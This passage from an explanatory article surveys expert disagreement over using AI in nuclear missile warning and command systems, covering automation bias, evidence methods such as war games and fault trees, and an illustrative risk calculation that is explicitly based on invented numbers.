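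Trinkunas and Lin also set out the opposite case. A country may be able to deceive an AI surveillance network, which would give an attacker reason to doubt that a first strike would work. Russia and Ukraine have used drones, cyber weapons and advanced missiles in a long war without causing nuclear escalation so far. This evidence is useful but comes from one war, and in autumn 2022 the Biden administration seriously feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons.

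Lin's own essay for the roundtable is about excessive optimism when armed forces choose new technology. In the journal's podcast, *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), he explained that supporters of a new technology can describe its benefits and skip the difficulties because nobody has it yet. This can distort comparisons with an old warning system whose faults are well known. Critics can make the opposite mistake by comparing the present system with an imaginary AI that fails in every way.

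### Could both sides be right?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), another essay in the roundtable, Michael Horowitz suggests that optimists and pessimists may be right at different times. Horowitz is a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He thinks it is too early for evidence to settle the argument, and proposes that trust in a new technology often goes through three stages.

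At first, people trust a new technology more than it deserves. Automation bias is most dangerous at this stage because users stop looking for errors. After accidents or disappointments, trust can fall too far even as the technology improves. Horowitz cites the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. In missile warning, staff at this stage might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. With more experience, people's trust comes to match the technology's performance.

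Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy software that still has serious reliability problems. He adds that trusting the software slightly too little might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

The three stages are an idea, not a measured pattern, and Horowitz notes that some technologies skip the early excitement. The third stage may also be hard to reach in missile warning, because operators get plenty of practice with harmless events but none with a mass attack, and developers may replace a model before anyone learns its weaknesses. Operators' trust in the model could then match its performance on ordinary days and still be badly wrong in a war.

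Horowitz's main prediction is that a government confident in its second-strike capability will have little reason to accept unreliable AI in return for speed, while one that fears losing its weapons may think the risk worthwhile. He and his colleagues made the same argument in 2019, and he now gives North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples of countries that might be tempted. He expects some authoritarian leaders to be tempted too, because automation would reduce their dependence on officers they don't trust.

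If he is right, studies of the United States may understate the danger. The United States has submarines that are hard to find, publishes more about its plans than its rivals do, and can wait before responding. A country with few missiles and little warning time has more to gain from automation, and outsiders would probably know less about how it tested the software.

### What the disagreements are about

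Most of these analysts agree that people must decide whether to launch, that a person who only approves a machine's answer is a weak safeguard, and that better warning could help. More evidence would settle only some of their remaining disagreements.

Several of the disagreements among analysts are about facts. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. That month, the Space Force accepted missile-warning software that its developer says uses machine learning throughout. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative stated that integration had begun. Some of this disagreement comes from how people define AI and NC3, but governments could settle much of it by publishing what the software does.

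Analysts also disagree about a factual question, whether AI could find hidden weapons. Sethi worries that it could help reveal mobile missiles and submarines. Horowitz answers that an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, send their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. At sea, the attacker would also need very large numbers of sensors with better batteries. Tests could reduce this uncertainty, but the results would probably stay secret.

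Analysts also disagree about how sensibly governments will behave. Horowitz, setting out the optimistic case, argues that armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control. Trinkunas and Lin argue that people under pressure depart from rational choice in large and systematic ways. Both can be true of the same government, which might test software carefully for years and then trust it too much in a crisis.

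Other disagreements are about values. Shanahan wants more proof of safety before AI affects nuclear decisions, while Peters emphasises what would be lost by refusing a useful tool. They could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. Lin also thinks that decisions about nuclear weapons need wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people without a real fear of nuclear war should probably not make those decisions. That objection would remain even if a model could predict enemy reactions perfectly.

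The hardest disagreements are about how safe the world would be without AI. Horowitz asks whether the world avoided accidental nuclear war during the Cold War through luck or skill. If it was luck, he argues, adding complicated software to a fragile system is inherently risky. If it was skill, trained operators may be able to manage the software too. But someone who believes it was luck could also conclude that the present system is too dangerous to leave alone.

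Nuclear posture is also part of the baseline. Lin argues that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command without knowing which weapons a country has and when it plans to fire them. If the United States got rid of its silo-based missiles, it would have much less reason to launch on warning, and a false alarm from any system would be less dangerous. That would reduce both the harm AI could prevent by improving warning and the harm it could cause through a false alarm.

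### How can anyone study a war that has not happened?

No country has ever launched nuclear weapons because of a false alarm, so researchers can't compare the rates of such launches with and without AI. They have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

Interviews and workshops are good for finding out what could go wrong, because an operator may know about a weakness that no outsider has considered. But these methods are poor at showing how often a failure would happen. Agreement among 30 specialists may also be weaker evidence than it seems if they have read the same papers and attended the same meetings.

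Surveys can show how widespread an opinion is among experts, but the experts may all be wrong. In a 2017 survey cited by Horowitz, AI researchers estimated on average that an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. AI was producing original mathematical proofs within nine years.

War games can reveal an unexpected chain of events, and researchers can rerun a game with one condition changed. But players know that nobody will die, and the designers choose the crisis. Shanahan calls exercises and war games "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can capture the whole of NC3 during a real crisis. The research is also uneven. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* counts scores of projects on AI's readiness to use nuclear weapons, but far fewer seem to have tested how warning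 officers work with a missile classifier.

Historical cases involve real equipment and real fear, and they include accidents that no designer would have thought of. During the Cuban missile crisis, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, signalling that war had started. Trinkunas and Lin, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, recount that an officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

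The risk of accidental nuclear war is hard to estimate from history. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have had long-range missiles ready to fire for about 65 years without an accidental nuclear war. If the risk had been the same every year, that record would be compatible with any risk up to about 4.5% a year. Confirming a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year would take roughly 30,000 years without such a war.

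Analysts can use a fault tree to estimate the risk of a disaster. They list the failures that could combine to cause it and estimate the probability of each. For a mistaken launch, they might multiply the chance of a false alarm by the chance that the second sensor is also wrong and the chance that the leader then launches. If each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of a thousand. Analysts could also leave out a possible cause, such as a bear setting off an alarm.

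A fault tree is more useful for comparing two designs. If new software halves the chance of a false alarm and leaves the other probabilities on that path unchanged, it halves the risk from that path, whatever those probabilities are. The disagreement over AI is largely about whether it would change those other probabilities.

### A simple ledger

The formula used earlier, F × L + D, put every route to nuclear use except false alarms into D. Splitting D into two parts makes it easier to compare what the different authors worry about:

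annual risk = f × q + s + n

Here f is the number of false alarms that reach leaders each year, and q is the chance that any one of them leads to a launch. The term s is the yearly chance of a deliberate first strike, including one that grows out of a conventional war, and n is the yearly risk from new failures that AI introduces. To avoid double counting, f includes only the kinds of false alarm that the present system already produces.

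Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaders now receive one false alarm every ten years (f = 0.1) and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch (q = 0.001). Better software cuts f to 0.02, but leaders trust the system more, so q rises to 0.004. The first term, f × q, falls modestly from 0.00010 to 0.00008. If new failures add 0.00003, the two terms other than s total 0.00011, which is more than the original 0.00010.

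The table shows the same figures as chances in 100,000 per year. It also assumes that s is 100 in 100,000, or 0.001.

| Case | False alarms (f × q) | New failures (n) | First strike (s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 10 | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| With AI, no new failures | 8 | 0 | 100 | 108 |
| With AI and new failures | 8 | 3 | 100 | 111 |
| Same, but rivals feel threatened and s rises 5% | 8 | 3 | 105 | 116 |
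| Same, but a surprise attack looks less promising and s falls 5% | 8 | 3 | 95 | 106 |

The result depends heavily on how much leaders trust the system. If q had stayed at 0.001, the false-alarm term would have fallen to 2 in 100,000, and AI would have been worthwhile even with the new failures. Training that kept leaders from trusting the system too much could therefore be as valuable as better software. But training might not hold q down completely, because a better detector also makes each alarm more believable.

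The evidence is best for f, at least at the lower levels of the warning system, because armed forces keep records of false tracks and alarms that engineers can use to test new software. The 80% fall in this example matches the cut in false tracks that the Space Force reported for Northrop Grumman's classifier. But staff already dismiss nearly all false tracks, so removing 80% of them doesn't mean that 80% fewer false alarms will reach a president.

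The evidence about q comes mostly from experiments with people who have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz cites a study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid. People without the aid did better than those whose aid was very reliable but not perfect. This suggests that software can make people less careful, but it doesn't show how much a president's behaviour would change. There are also too few historical cases to estimate q precisely. Even if leaders had received five serious false alarms and launched on none, q could still be as high as 45%.

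Laboratory tests show that AI can miss targets in unfamiliar images and that people can fool it, but they don't measure how often both the other sensors and the staff would miss such a failure.

The evidence is weakest for s, the yearly probability of a first strike. Researchers can study which weapons rivals build, what officials say and how players behave in war games, but they can't calculate s from any of this. Governments also have reasons to exaggerate or hide their fears.

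Yet a small change in s, the chance of a first strike, can decide whether AI raises or lowers the overall risk. In the table, the software and its side effects add 1 in 100,000 to the total, which is only 1% of s. If better warning made a first strike just over 1% less likely, AI would reduce the overall risk. If rivals reacted badly and s rose by 5%, that rise would add five times as much risk as the software and its side effects.

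This depends on the starting value of s. If s were only 1 in 100,000, it would have to double to add as much risk as the software and its side effects do. Someone who thinks nuclear war would most likely begin deliberately should therefore pay most attention to Sethi's concerns about rivals, while someone who thinks it would most likely begin by accident has more reason to worry, as Lin and Horowitz do, about how far leaders trust the machine.
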